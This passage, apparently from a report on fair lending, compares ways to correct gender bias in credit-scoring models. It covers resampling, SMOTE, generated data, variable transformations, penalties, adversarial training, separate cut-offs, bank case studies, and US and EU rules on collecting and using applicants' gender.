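The bank in the example has neither problem. Its repayment records are accurate, and it would misjudge people with short tenure even if its data included as many women as men. Neither set of weights lets a blind model tell the women with short tenure from the riskier men. A lender therefore has to find out why its model is wrong before it chooses a correction.

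Published tests of reweighing often don't separate these causes. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) found that reweighing improved group fairness in all three datasets tested, but it measured fairness in the reweighted data, where the weights remove the gap by construction. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) measured fairness in the models' predictions and found only modest gains. When the models learned from a fixed dataset, they also performed worse in every scenario. *FairReweighing* (2025) applied reweighing by gender to the German Credit data, where the equal-opportunity gap was already close to zero. It also used the miscoded gender column, so the result shows nothing about women.

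### Balancing defaults and repayments

Engineers more often balance the outcomes, because a model that sees few defaults may predict repayment for almost everyone. They can delete repayers or copy defaulters, but the best-known method is SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, which Chawla and colleagues published in 2002. It creates artificial defaulters in four steps:

1. Pick a real defaulter.
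2. Find that person's five nearest neighbours among the other defaulters.
3. Choose one of the five at random.
4. Place a new defaulter at a random point on the line between the two.

In symbols, with λ a random number between 0 and 1,

new record = first defaulter + λ × (neighbour − first defaulter)

If the first defaulter earns $20,000 after two years in the job, the neighbour earns $24,000 after four, and λ is 0.25, the artificial defaulter earns $21,000 after two and a half years. The method assumes that someone whose attributes fall between those of two defaulters would also default. This is a strong assumption in lending, because most people who resemble a defaulter repay.

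Balancing the outcomes also distorts the predicted probabilities, because the model learns from data in which half of all borrowers default. Suppose the bank in the example keeps all 63 defaulters and a random 63 of its 937 repayers. The odds of default in the data become about 15 times too high. On average, the estimate for short tenure rises from 9.75% to about 62%, and the estimate for long tenure from 4% to about 38%, so the bank would refuse everyone at a cut-off of 9%.

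For random deletion there is an exact correction:

true odds = model's odds × share of repayers kept

The bank kept 6.7% of its repayers. The model's odds of default for short tenure are about 1.61, and multiplying them by 0.067 gives 0.108, or a probability of 9.75%. This is the same probability as before the bank removed the other repayers, but the model is now noisier.

This correction doesn't work for SMOTE, as Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, points out, because the artificial records change what defaulters look like as well as how many there are. The lender has to recalibrate instead, by using real records it kept out of training to learn which default rate goes with each score. Liu tested this on five public datasets with two kinds of tree-based model, and measured the average gap between predicted and actual rates:

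| Treatment | Average gap, five datasets | Gap in German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.100 |
| Deleting the majority outcome | 0.186 | 0.181 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.025 | 0.043 |

The German figures do not use gender, so the coding error does not affect them. Recalibration clearly helps, but Liu did not recalibrate a model trained on the original data, so the experiment does not show that SMOTE contributed anything. If anything, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.850 with no treatment to 0.846 after SMOTE and this form of recalibration.

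Much larger tests give little reason to use SMOTE with strong models. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, compared it with no resampling in 636 combinations of dataset and model. It raised the AUC in only half of them, and in 470 it increased a standard measure of error in the predicted probabilities. It did better on a measure that rewards identifying defaulters and repayers about equally often, but with strong tree-based models a lender could improve that measure more by moving the cut-off instead. An older benchmark that they cite found higher average AUCs with SMOTE, but it tested weaker models. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of medical risk models, also advises against routine rebalancing when the probabilities matter.

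If an analyst creates SMOTE's artificial records before setting aside the test data, some will be near-copies of test records, and the model will look better than it is. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of applied papers that 37% make this mistake, so published successes with SMOTE need checking for it.

Balancing outcomes can also widen the gap between women and men. Chakraborty, Majumder and Menzies (2021), in *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, used US census data to predict who had a high income. With ordinary logistic regression, the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified differed by 24 percentage points between the sexes, and SMOTE raised the difference to 37. They attribute the increase to SMOTE ignoring gender when it adds high earners, most of whom are men. But randomly deleting low earners, which adds no men, produced almost the same gap,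 36 points. A more likely explanation is that both methods made the model label far more people as high earners, and most of the newly identified high earners were men.

### Artificial records designed to be fair

Chakraborty and colleagues propose an alternative, Fair-SMOTE, which balances gender and outcome together. It divides the data into women who defaulted, women who repaid, men who defaulted and men who repaid, then adds artificial people until every group is as large as the largest. In the job-tenure example, each group would need 700 people, so the bank would have to invent 687 women who defaulted from 13 real ones. The estimate for short tenure would be about 59%, or 8.7% after correcting for the true default rate, so the bank would again approve the 250 risky men.

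The method then flips the gender on every record and deletes any record for which this changes a model's prediction, assuming that its outcome is biased. A record can fail this check even if nothing is wrong with it. With a gender-aware model and a 9% cut-off, all 400 customers with short tenure would fail, because the same form indicates a different risk for a woman than for a man.

On the Taiwanese credit-card data, the model caught defaulters at different rates for women and men, and Fair-SMOTE narrowed that gap from 8 percentage points to 3. Accuracy fell from 78% to 68%, and the share of good payers whom the model wrongly expected to default, and whom a bank might therefore refuse, rose from 7% to 26%. Chakraborty and colleagues say their method achieves fairness without compromising performance, but they base this on measures that heavily reward catching defaulters.

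Newer methods generate the whole dataset. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces artificial records while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other makes the artificial records more realistic. *FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for unfairness during the last quarter of training. One version penalises gaps in approval rates, and the other penalises departures from equalised odds. The table gives the results by sex for a decision tree, on the Taiwanese data and on customers of a Central Asian fintech company. Each gap is the size of the difference in percentage points, regardless of which sex did better.

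| Data | Records used | Approval gap, everyone | Approval gap, good payers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Real | 3.8 | 3.0 | 72.5% |
| | Approval-rate version | 3.7 | 2.0 | 79.5% |
| | Equalised-odds version | 3.3 | 1.7 | 76.7% |
| Central Asia | Real | 3.0 | 0.0 | 99.8% |
| | Approval-rate version | 5.3 | 4.5 | 85.1% |
| | Equalised-odds version | 0.1 | 0.9 | 86.6% |

Fairness and accuracy both seem to improve on the Taiwanese data, but the researchers evidently tested each model on artificial customers like those it had learned from. In their German results, models that gave everyone the same prediction were right 81% of the time with one generator's data and 73% with another's, which can only happen if the test data differ. The higher accuracy for Taiwan may therefore mean only that artificial customers are easier to predict than real ones. The Central Asian results are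 hard to interpret for another reason, since an accuracy of 99.8% on real borrowers suggests that one of the columns reveals the outcome. Their German results by sex also use the miscoded column.

A lender that wants to use artificial data should train its model on that data and then test the model on real customer records. The study does not show how well that would work.

### Transforming the variables

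A lender can also change the values in the records so that they no longer reveal gender. The disparate impact remover, which Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015, adjusts one column at a time. It ranks women among women and men among men, then gives people with the same rank the same new value. If the median income is $20,000 for women and $30,000 for men, the median woman and the median man might both get $25,000. The method assumes that people with the same rank in their own group deserve the same treatment, and therefore that any difference between the groups is irrelevant to risk.

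In the job-tenure example, 60% of women and a third of men have short tenure. To make both shares 40%, the bank could falsely relabel 50 women with short tenure as having long tenure, and 50 men with long tenure as having short tenure. The model would then estimate a 9.5% risk for short tenure, and the bank would refuse 40% of each sex, which satisfies statistical parity. But it would still refuse 100 women with a 6% risk, and it would now also refuse 50 men with a 4% risk.

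Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues raise three practical objections. Decisions become harder to explain, because the model uses adjusted values that the customer would not recognise. The lender needs to know each new applicant's gender to adjust the form. And people may think it unfair to treat the same answer differently for women and men.

Transforming one column at a time also misses combined proxies. At the hypothetical bank where children and working hours together revealed gender, half of each sex had children and half worked part-time, so the remover would change nothing. De-Diego and colleagues use optimal transport, which can handle combined proxies. It treats each customer as a point in a space with one dimension per variable, and moves women and men to a common distribution between their original ones while keeping the total squared distance moved as small as possible. The basic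 method only determines where to move customers already in the data. De-Diego and colleagues extend it to new applicants by interpolating smoothly between known customers, which works only if the new applicants resemble those customers.

Experiments with these transformations give mixed results. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang Thi Thu, Doan and colleagues, 2024) applied the disparate impact remover to five credit datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. On the Taiwanese data, it narrowed the gap between men and women in the share of good payers wrongly refused from 3.9 to 3.1 percentage points for a decision tree, while accuracy fell from 72.8% to 71.9%. For another type of model, the gap grew from almost zero to 1.6 points. The study split the data only once, and with about 7,000 good payers in the test set, chance could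 easily produce changes of around a point.

The same study tested learned representations, which replace all of a customer's variables with a code designed to hide the sensitive attribute. On the Central Asian data, a neural network trained on these codes approved everyone, so it had no gap in approval rates or error rates. Its accuracy was 91%. The study also found no gaps in the German data, where it used the faulty gender column, again because everyone was approved.

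### Collecting the missing information

These methods give a bank no new information about its customers. The only direct way to learn whether applicants it would normally refuse will repay is to lend to some of them. Suppose the bank in the example lends to a random fifth of the people with short tenure. It then gives each of their records a weight of five, so that together they represent everyone with short tenure. The choice has to be random, because if officers pick the applicants who seem most promising, the records will make the rest look safer than they are.

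This is slow and costs money. Out of every 1,000 applicants, the bank would lend to only 30 women and 50 men with short tenure. To measure a 6% default rate to within three percentage points, the bank needs about 240 women, which would take 8,000 applicants. By then it would also have lent to 400 men with short tenure. About 48 of those men and 14 of the women would have defaulted, and some of the borrowers who defaulted would have been better off without the loan.

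Even complete repayment records would not correct the blind model, which would still estimate 9.75% for everyone with short tenure. The bank also needs to know why a customer's tenure is short. Suppose it asks, and finds that people returning from a career break default at 4% and people who lost a job at 14%, whatever their gender:

| Reason for short tenure | Women | Men | Default rate | Decision |
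|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 120 | 50 | 4% | Approve |
| Lost job | 30 | 200 | 14% | Refuse |

These figures match the original default rates of 6% for women and 12% for men. A blind model that includes the new answer estimates everyone's risk correctly. It approves most women with short tenure and refuses most men with short tenure, but it treats any two people with the same answers the same way.

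In practice, questions will rarely work this well, and some applicants will give whatever answer they think will get them the loan. The answer is also a proxy for gender, because 120 of the 170 people returning from a career break are women. A rule against proxies would therefore require deleting it.

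## Correcting the model or the approval threshold

A lender that can't get better information about its customers can leave their records alone and change the model instead, or change the cut-off it applies to the model's estimates. The bank in the job-tenure example can simply give the model gender as an input, so that it distinguishes the women with short tenure (a 6% risk) from the men (12%). At the 9% cut-off, the decisions change as follows:

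| Model | Women approved | Men approved | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 100 of 250 | 500 of 750 | 24 of 600 (4.0%) |
| Aware | 250 of 250 | 500 of 750 | 33 of 750 (4.4%) |

The bank makes 150 more loans at a risk it already accepts, and no man loses a loan he would otherwise have had. But the approval-rate ratio is still 0.67, with men now the disadvantaged group. Equalizing approval rates would therefore make the bank's decisions less accurate.

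### Penalties and constraints in training

An ordinary training algorithm minimises the average loss. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

average loss + η × unfairness

The lender chooses η, which sets how much accuracy it will give up for fairness. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, tested eight corrections on credit data, including a penalty that Kamishima and colleagues proposed in 2012, called the prejudice remover. It measures unfairness by how much information the decision and the sensitive attribute carry about each other:

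unfairness = Σ P(decision, gender) × ln [P(decision, gender) / (P(decision) × P(gender))]

The sum covers women approved, women refused, men approved and men refused. If approval is independent of gender, each fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. In the job-tenure example, the penalty is 0.027 for the blind model's decisions and 0.085 for the aware model's. The aware model's penalty is about three times as large even though all its estimates are right. Everyone the bank refuses under that model is a man, so its decisions reveal more about gender.

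A penalty does little for a blind model that uses only tenure. It can pull the estimates for short and long tenure closer together, but it can't separate the women with short tenure from the men with short tenure. If the average estimate stays at 6.3%, lowering the estimate for short tenure to 9% raises the estimate for long tenure to 4.5%. The bank then approves everyone, including the 250 men with a 12% risk.

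A constraint sets a limit on unfairness instead of a price. The lender minimises the average loss on condition that

lower group's approval rate / higher group's approval rate ≥ σ

Setting σ = 0.8 gives the four-fifths rule. To meet it, the bank with the aware model would have to refuse 42 women with a 6% risk or approve 100 men with a 12% risk. An algorithm by Celis and colleagues lets the lender replace approval rates with another measure, such as the share of approved applicants who repay.

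### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses two neural networks. The first estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. The second, called the adversary, receives that estimate along with the applicant's true outcome and learns to predict gender from them. The computer then adjusts the first network's weights to reduce

first network's loss − α × adversary's loss

so the first network improves when its own predictions are right and the adversary's are wrong. The two take turns until, ideally, the estimate reveals nothing about gender beyond what the outcome already reveals. That is equalised odds. If the adversary did not receive the outcome, the same procedure would push towards statistical parity.

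Among people who repaid in the job-tenure example, women make up 39% of those with a high risk estimate and 17% of those with a low one. The adversary can use this difference to predict sex, so training pushes the first network to rely less on tenure. This would happen even if short tenure meant the same risk for both sexes, because women would still have short tenure more often. Adversarial training can therefore remove useful information along with harmful information, and α controls how much of both it removes.

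### Separate cut-offs

A bank can keep its model and change only the cut-off. The blind model gives everyone with short tenure an estimate of 9.75%. If the bank sets the cut-off at 10% for women and leaves it at 9% for men, it makes the same decisions as it would with the aware model.

Reject option classification, a method by Kamiran and colleagues, applies this idea only to borderline cases. The lender picks a band of estimates around the cut-off, then approves everyone in the band who belongs to the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone else in it. A band from 8% to 10% would again reproduce the aware model's decisions. But in a bank with more varied estimates, the method would also refuse men just below the old cut-off, whom the bank used to approve.

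Hardt and colleagues proposed choosing cut-offs that satisfy equalised odds, which can require approving some applicants at random. The bank's model is worse at telling good payers from defaulters among women than among men, and no cut-off can fix that. If the bank keeps its original decisions on women, it can give men the same error rates only by approving a random 51% of the men with long tenure and 17% of those with short tenure. It would turn away 244 men with a 4% risk of default, and no woman would gain anything.

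### Two banks in Africa

Caire and Fernandez Vidal compared several of these options using 15,138 buy-now-pay-later loans from TymeBank in South Africa. The bank's actual scorecard does not use gender. Women held 68% of the loans, and 6.4% of their loans went bad, compared with 8.1% of men's. The researchers asked how many of these borrowers the bank could have approved if it wanted only 5% of loans to go bad. The last column gives the average approval rate, weighted by the number of women and men.

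| Rule | Women approved | Men approved | Women's bad loans | Men's bad loans | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model, one cut-off | 78.6% | 78.9% | 4.3% | 6.4% | 79% |
| Gender as an input, one cut-off | 84.6% | 75.4% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 82% |
| Blind model, separate cut-offs | 88.5% | 68.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 82% |
| Separate models and cut-offs | 89.6% | 69.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 83% |

Every alternative let the bank lend to more people at the same overall risk. Most of the gain came from using gender at all, and the more elaborate methods added little. Unlike in the job-tenure example, part of the gain came from treating men less favorably, because the bank held its total risk fixed.

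The separate cut-offs may go too far. They equalise the average share of bad loans, but a group's average is a poor guide to the risk of the last person approved, as the discussion of inframarginality showed. In the bank's risk bands, 10.2% of men's loans in the second-riskiest band went bad, compared with 11.9% of women's loans in the riskiest. A bank that approves women in the riskiest band but refuses men in the second-riskiest turns away men who are safer than some of the women it accepts. Including gender in the model and using a single cut-off avoids this if the estimates are accurate.

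The figures above come from applying new rules to old loans, but AB Bank Zambia has used gender in live lending. Its first scorecard for microloans, in 2019, included gender as one of 14 characteristics, accounting for about 5% of the maximum score. Before then, women had received 57% of the bank's microloans, and 5% of their loans went bad, compared with 7% of men's. Of the more than 16,500 loans the bank issued with the scorecard between 2020 and 2023, women received 60%, and 3.5% of loans to each sex went bad.

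Equal repayment is consistent with the extra points for women being about right. But the bank introduced scoring and the gender points together, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the gender points. The fall in bad loans for both sexes has another explanation, since the figures exclude loans to clients who failed the scorecard and often went through a longer traditional review. The rise in women's share is small enough to have many possible causes.

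### Separate models for women and men

Including gender as an input lets a simple scorecard raise or lower every woman's estimate by the same amount. Training separate models for women and men also lets each variable have a different weight for each gender. In the job-tenure example, separate models give the right estimate for all four groups. However, each model is trained on fewer people, which matters most for the smaller group.

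Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024), in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, tried this with RappiCard Mexico, a credit card company that a bank and a delivery app own jointly. None of the customers had enough credit history for an ordinary credit score. The researchers instead used the type of phone, the email provider, past orders through the app and similar data. They had repayment records for 46,928 women and 76,114 men, and counted anyone more than 60 days overdue as a defaulter. They compared a pooled model of boosted trees, which included gender, with two separate ones. At a cut-off of 20%, the models gave these decisions on customers held back for testing:

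| Decision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Both refuse | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| Only the separate model approves | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Only the pooled model approves | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The separate model would give cards to 12.3% of the women whom the pooled model would refuse, and would refuse 4.0% of the women whom the pooled model would approve. Women's approval rate rises from 54.2% to 57.7%, and men's barely changes. Chioda and colleagues conclude that the separate models identify low-risk women whom a pooled model fails to identify.

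The results support the rise in approvals better than they support the explanation that the separate model is better at recognising safe women. If that explanation were right, the AUC among women should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.740. The default rate among all approved customers rose from 9.8% to 10.2%, although the lender would have made only about 2% more loans. These figures imply roughly 300 additional loans and 80 additional defaults in the test data, so the net additional lending was far riskier than the average loan and perhaps riskier than the lender's own cut-off. The numbers are small, and chance could account for some of the difference. The paper doesn't report the default rate of the women who gained approval, which would settle the question.

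About 5% of men also got a different decision, although most of the pooled model's data already came from men. Retraining a flexible model always changes the decisions for some borderline applicants, which probably explains part of the change among women too. Still, the Mexican result is much smaller and easier to believe than the 93% that Sean Higgins, one of the researchers, had reported from the Dominican Republic.

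All the customers in the test had already received a card under the company's older rules. The company plans to lend to a random sample of applicants whom the new model would refuse, which would show whether the results hold for them.

### Giving everyone the same value for one variable

If a single variable causes a gap, the lender can keep the trained model and enter the same value of that variable for every applicant. To choose the variable and its value, Hurlin and colleagues try every possible value of each variable that their diagnostic plot flags, rerunning the model and repeating the fairness test each time. They then choose the most accurate version that passes.

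On the German Credit data, treating every borrower as having no telephone worked best. The p-value for statistical parity rose from 0.02 to 0.52, while the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. Deleting a variable and retraining worked less well. When credit history, loan purpose or savings was deleted, the retrained tree still failed the parity test, presumably because it used other variables as substitutes. Deleting current account status reduced the AUC to 0.673.

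This only demonstrates how the method works, because the data have the miscoded gender column and the researchers measured accuracy on the same loans they had used for training. The most accurate choice was also not the cheapest for the bank. When Hurlin and colleagues counted a loan to a bad borrower as twice as costly as refusing a good one, the best option was to hold the loan's purpose constant. A search over many variables and values will also sometimes find a version that passes by luck.

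The method can't help if the variable is useful. In the job-tenure example, entering long tenure for everybody closes the gap, but the bank then has no information left and lends to all 1,000 applicants.

### Training with gender, then averaging it out

Pope and Sydnor proposed a more careful way to deal with proxies in 2011, which Hurlin and colleagues summarise. The lender trains an aware model so that each permitted variable gets its proper weight. When it scores applicants, it uses only the weights of the permitted variables, and gender no longer affects the result. Adding the average effect of gender to everyone's estimate keeps the estimates right overall. With tenure as the only other variable, the two steps are:

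training: risk = a + b × short tenure + c × woman

scoring: risk = a + b × short tenure + c × women's share of customers

This removes the omitted-variable bias from the weight on tenure. In the earlier example of that bias, where a quarter of customers are women, the estimates become:

| Customers | Actual default rate | Blind model | Gender averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, long tenure | 6% | 5.3% | 5% |
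| Women, long tenure | 2% | 5.3% | 5% |
| Men, short tenure | 12% | 10.5% | 11% |
| Women, short tenure | 8% | 10.5% | 11% |

Tenure now has its correct weight of 6 points, and women and men with the same form get the same estimate. But women with short tenure are worse off than under the blind model. That model slightly lowered their estimated risk because customers with short tenure were more likely to be women, the safer group, and averaging removes this reduction. If women were the riskier group, the blind model would raise the estimated risk of people with short tenure, and averaging would help them. The method suits a lender that objects to proxies on principle, but not one that wants to stop overestimating the risk of women.

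### Searching for an equally accurate model

Many different models can predict default about equally well. A lender can therefore set a minimum accuracy and look for the model with the smallest gap between groups:

minimise the gap, provided that AUC ≥ best AUC − tolerance

The lender needs data on gender to measure the gap, but the model it chooses can make decisions without that data. The candidate models may differ in their variables, their settings or the random choices made in training.

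Some evidence suggests that such a search can find a fairer model. When Hurlin and colleagues trained a decision tree with different settings, its result on statistical parity changed, and the version that passed was also more accurate, with an AUC of 0.887 compared with 0.839. In the Home Credit experiments, using gender only to choose the model's settings also reduced measured discrimination. This helped less than predicting each applicant's gender, but it keeps gender out of the decision entirely.

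However, searching through more models can't add information that the data lacks. With tenure as the only variable, every equally accurate blind model makes the same mistake about women with short tenure. The selected model's measured gap also tends to understate its true gap, because the smallest gap among several hundred models will be partly due to chance. The lender should measure the gap again on applicants whose data wasn't used in the search.

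### What the corrections cost

Kozodoi and colleagues made the broadest comparison of costs, using seven credit datasets with between 1,000 and 307,511 borrowers. Their sensitive attribute was age, with borrowers under 25 as the disadvantaged group. The table shows average changes relative to an uncorrected model, with the gap between the groups' error rates in the last column.

| Correction | Profit | Error-rate gap |
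|---|---|---|
| Reweighing the data | −23% | 61% smaller |
| Disparate impact remover | −11% | 5% smaller |
| Fairness penalty | −4% | 9% smaller |
| Adversarial training | −14% | 3% smaller |
| Fairness constraint | −7% | 21% larger |
| Reject option classification | −31% | 75% smaller |
| Cut-offs for equalised odds | −60% | 11% larger |
| Recalibration by group | −27% | 108% larger |

The methods that narrowed the gap most also cost the most, and three methods widened it. One of the three was designed to equalise error rates. It probably failed because the lender has to estimate those rates from few young borrowers, who made up 2% to 20% of each dataset, and cut-offs that fit one sample may not fit the next. Recalibration widened the gap because, if young borrowers default more often, correcting their estimated risk means refusing more of them. Where women repay better than men, the same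 correction would usually lead to more approvals for women.

Kozodoi and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic, reporting that a lender could bring the gap below 0.2 for about 5% of its profit, while closing it completely would cost more than 35%. But 0.2 is a gap of 20 percentage points, which most people would still call large. The 5% is also a best case, because it comes from picking the most favourable models after seeing their results on the test data.

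Their profit figures depend on generous assumptions about lending. A borrower who repays earns the lender 26.6% of the loan, and one who defaults costs it 27.5% on average. At those rates, a loan breaks even when the borrower has a 49% chance of defaulting. A bank with a 9% cut-off loses much more from each default relative to what it earns from each repaid loan, so the methods could rank differently there.

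The study also found that models with similar approval rates across groups tended to have similar error rates too, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two measures of fairness. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that a lender can track just one. But the measures agree partly because of how the error measure is defined. It averages the approval gap among good payers and the approval gap among defaulters, so it is close to the overall approval gap. The gaps being averaged can also cancel out if they have opposite signs.

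### Results by gender and from a southern European lender

Giang Thi Thu and colleagues compared methods with sex as the sensitive attribute. AdaFair, which builds fairness into boosting, performed best overall. Each time it adds a model, it gives more weight to people whom the earlier models treated unfairly. On the Taiwanese data, AdaFair was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for an ordinary decision tree. The gap between women and men in the share of good payers wrongly refused was 0.7 percentage points, down from 3.9.

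The comparison favors AdaFair more than it appears to. Predicting repayment for every customer would be right 78% of the time, so the ordinary tree was a weak baseline. Boosting alone could explain much of the improvement, but the study did not include an ordinary boosted model. The paper also describes AdaFair's performance as superior on a fifth dataset, from a 2009 data-mining competition, although AdaFair eliminated every gap between women and men there by giving everyone the same prediction.

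The effect of adjusting decisions after training varied by model. For a neural network on the Taiwanese data, a method that aims at equalised odds cut the gap among good payers from 4.8 points to 1.1 without reducing accuracy, but the network had been right only 58% of the time before the adjustment. The same method changed almost nothing for the decision tree.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. It paired each type of model with one correction:

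| Model | Correction | Approval-rate ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reweighing | 0.67 → 0.85 | 0.734 → 0.723 |
| Boosted trees | Adversarial training | 0.61 → 0.84 | 0.783 → 0.765 |
| Neural network | Reject option | 0.58 → 0.81 | 0.792 → 0.774 |

Each correction raises the ratio above four-fifths, but no two were tested on the same model, so the results can't show which is best. Reweighing reached the highest ratio, but it was applied to the logistic regression, which already had the highest uncorrected ratio, 0.67.

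The researcher defined the disadvantaged group by surname and postcode, so these results do not concern gender. Women already had a slightly higher approval rate than men, with a ratio of 1.07. The study's ratios are also weak evidence until someone resolves the contradictions in what it reports. The logistic regression reportedly approved 11.4% of the disadvantaged group and 17.1% of everyone else, but also 53% and 69% of the good payers in those groups. About 85% of all borrowers repaid, so approving more than half of the good payers should mean approving more than 40% of applicants. The models also reportedly did not use group membership, yet the published weights for the logistic regression include one for it.

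The study concludes that fairness can be achieved with little loss because the AUC fell by less than two points in each case. However, a small fall in AUC can come with a much larger fall in profit. In Kozodoi and colleagues' tests, reweighing lowered the AUC by 3% and profit by 23%.

### When the recorded outcomes are wrong

In the job-tenure example so far, the bank has recorded defaults correctly. Suppose instead that it counts a man as a defaulter after two missed payments and a woman after one, and that this triples women's recorded default rates. Women with long tenure now appear to default at 12% and women with short tenure at 18%, though by the standard for men the rates are still 4% and 6%.

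| Approach | Women approved | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Aware model | 0 of 250 | Both recorded rates are above 9% |
| Blind model | 100 of 250 | Men's records bring the estimate for long tenure down to 5.3% |
| Blind model, then equal approval rates | 167 of 250 | The bank adds 67 women with short tenure |

The aware model, which was the best solution when the records were right, is the worst now that they are wrong. Leaving gender out reduces the effect of the error, and equalizing approval rates reduces it further. Equal opportunity would be less reliable here because its comparison would exclude all the women the bank had wrongly recorded as defaulters.

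Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, argue that the right correction depends on whether the bias lies in the recorded outcomes or in how people were selected for the data. They also show that minimising a fairness measure doesn't always produce the fairest result. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

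Another approach is to allow for the uncertainty. In the simulations of *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026), a decision-maker that also considered outcomes it had not observed made fairer decisions as the recorded outcomes became more biased, without any explicit fairness rule. This reduced profit somewhat when the records were accurate, but not when they were even slightly biased.

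A lender can't tell from the repayment column alone which situation it is in. It has to look at how the data in it were produced, for example by checking whether staff gave women and men the same time to catch up on a missed payment.

### Unequal treatment, failed loans and fading gains

Separate cut-offs for women and men can correct a model that gives the same score to people with different risks. The blind model does this in the job-tenure example, and a higher cut-off for women corrects the error. Critics object that separate cut-offs treat equal risks unequally. If a woman with a 9.5% risk gets a loan and a man with the same risk doesn't, he has a reasonable complaint. This objection is valid for cut-offs that go beyond correcting the model. If short tenure meant a 12% risk for everyone, approving only the women would need a different defence, such as making up for past exclusion. A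 lender can find out which case it is in by comparing default rates among the women and men it only just approved.

The second objection is that loans can hurt borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that someone wrongly refused loses an opportunity, while someone who defaults is left with debt and will find it harder to borrow again. If one group repays less often, equal approval rates will produce more defaults in that group, and a policy meant to help it could widen the gap in wealth. This is a strong argument against lending to people whose true risk is high. It doesn't apply to the aware model in the example, which lends to women with a 6% risk when the bank already accepts 9%.

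A refusal also doesn't always keep someone out of debt, because some applicants will borrow elsewhere on worse terms. Chioda and colleagues cite a national survey in which Mexican women were less likely than men to have a bank credit card and more likely to have a store card, which typically charges more interest.

Finally, gains may fade as applicants respond to the new rules. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* acknowledges that corrections may perform differently once applicants adapt and the lender's decisions shape its future data. A couple might apply in the wife's name because women get better terms. News of easier approval might also attract riskier women. If 100 women who had recently lost their jobs applied to the bank in the example and defaulted at 14%, the default rate for women with short tenure would rise from 6% to 9.2%. A model trained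 on the old records would keep approving them.

The bank would at least see the additional defaults within a year or two, and could then retrain the model or ask applicants why their tenure was short. A bank that refuses these women does not find out whether they would have repaid.

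## What the law lets lenders collect, test and correct

The simplest correction in the job-tenure example was to give the model gender as an input. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom forbid this, while Singapore may allow it. Legal systems differ more on whether lenders may record gender, and on whether they must justify unequal results from a model that doesn't use it.

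The main US statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress re-enacted the Act and added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and the receipt of public assistance. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Federal Reserve wrote and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011. This history comes from the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which rewrote important parts of the regulation.

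### Recording an applicant's gender

For most consumer loans, Regulation B bars US lenders from asking about an applicant's sex. However, the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires larger mortgage lenders to record each applicant's sex, race and ethnicity. These lenders can therefore compare women's and men's approval rates from their own files. A card issuer usually has to infer gender from first names, as the platform in the audit by Coots and colleagues did.

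Lenders will also have to collect data on small-business loans, including whether women own the business. Collection must begin by 1 January 2028 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The final rule is narrower than the 2023 version, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

Under a little-known exception for other credit, a lender may ask applicants their sex to test its own compliance with ECOA, provided it tells them why it is asking and that they need not answer. The US rules that Kelley and colleagues simulated, under which lenders can neither collect nor use gender, are therefore stricter than the real ones. The 2026 changes did not change the rules on what lenders may ask, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that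 opposes the changes. Lenders can apparently also keep inferring gender to monitor their results. This is how the law firm Husch Blackwell interprets the Bureau's replies to industry comments in its guide for lenders, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

In the EU, a lender may record gender if it has a lawful reason and collects no more data than it needs. The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in January 2025 to a French rail company that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" when they bought a ticket. The Court held that the company did not need this information to address customers politely. A bank that needs gender data to check for discrimination has a better reason, but it should tell customers why it is collecting the data.

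The EU's AI Act contains a special permission to use sensitive data for finding and correcting bias. It applies to what EU data-protection law calls special categories, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, which firms may normally process only in limited circumstances. Gender and age are not special categories, so firms can use them under the ordinary rules without this permission.

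The permission matters for a bank that wants to test its model by ethnicity, but the bank may use the data only if artificial or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Some columns are harder to classify, because the Court ruled in 2022 that the special categories also include information that indirectly reveals sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name.

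UK data-protection law still follows the EU model closely. Singapore's law has no separate list of special categories and generally requires a reasonable purpose and the customer's consent.

### Using gender in the decision

A US lender may not count an applicant's sex for or against them. This rules out giving a model gender as an input, or using separate models or cut-offs for women and men, even though a model that uses gender may be more accurate.

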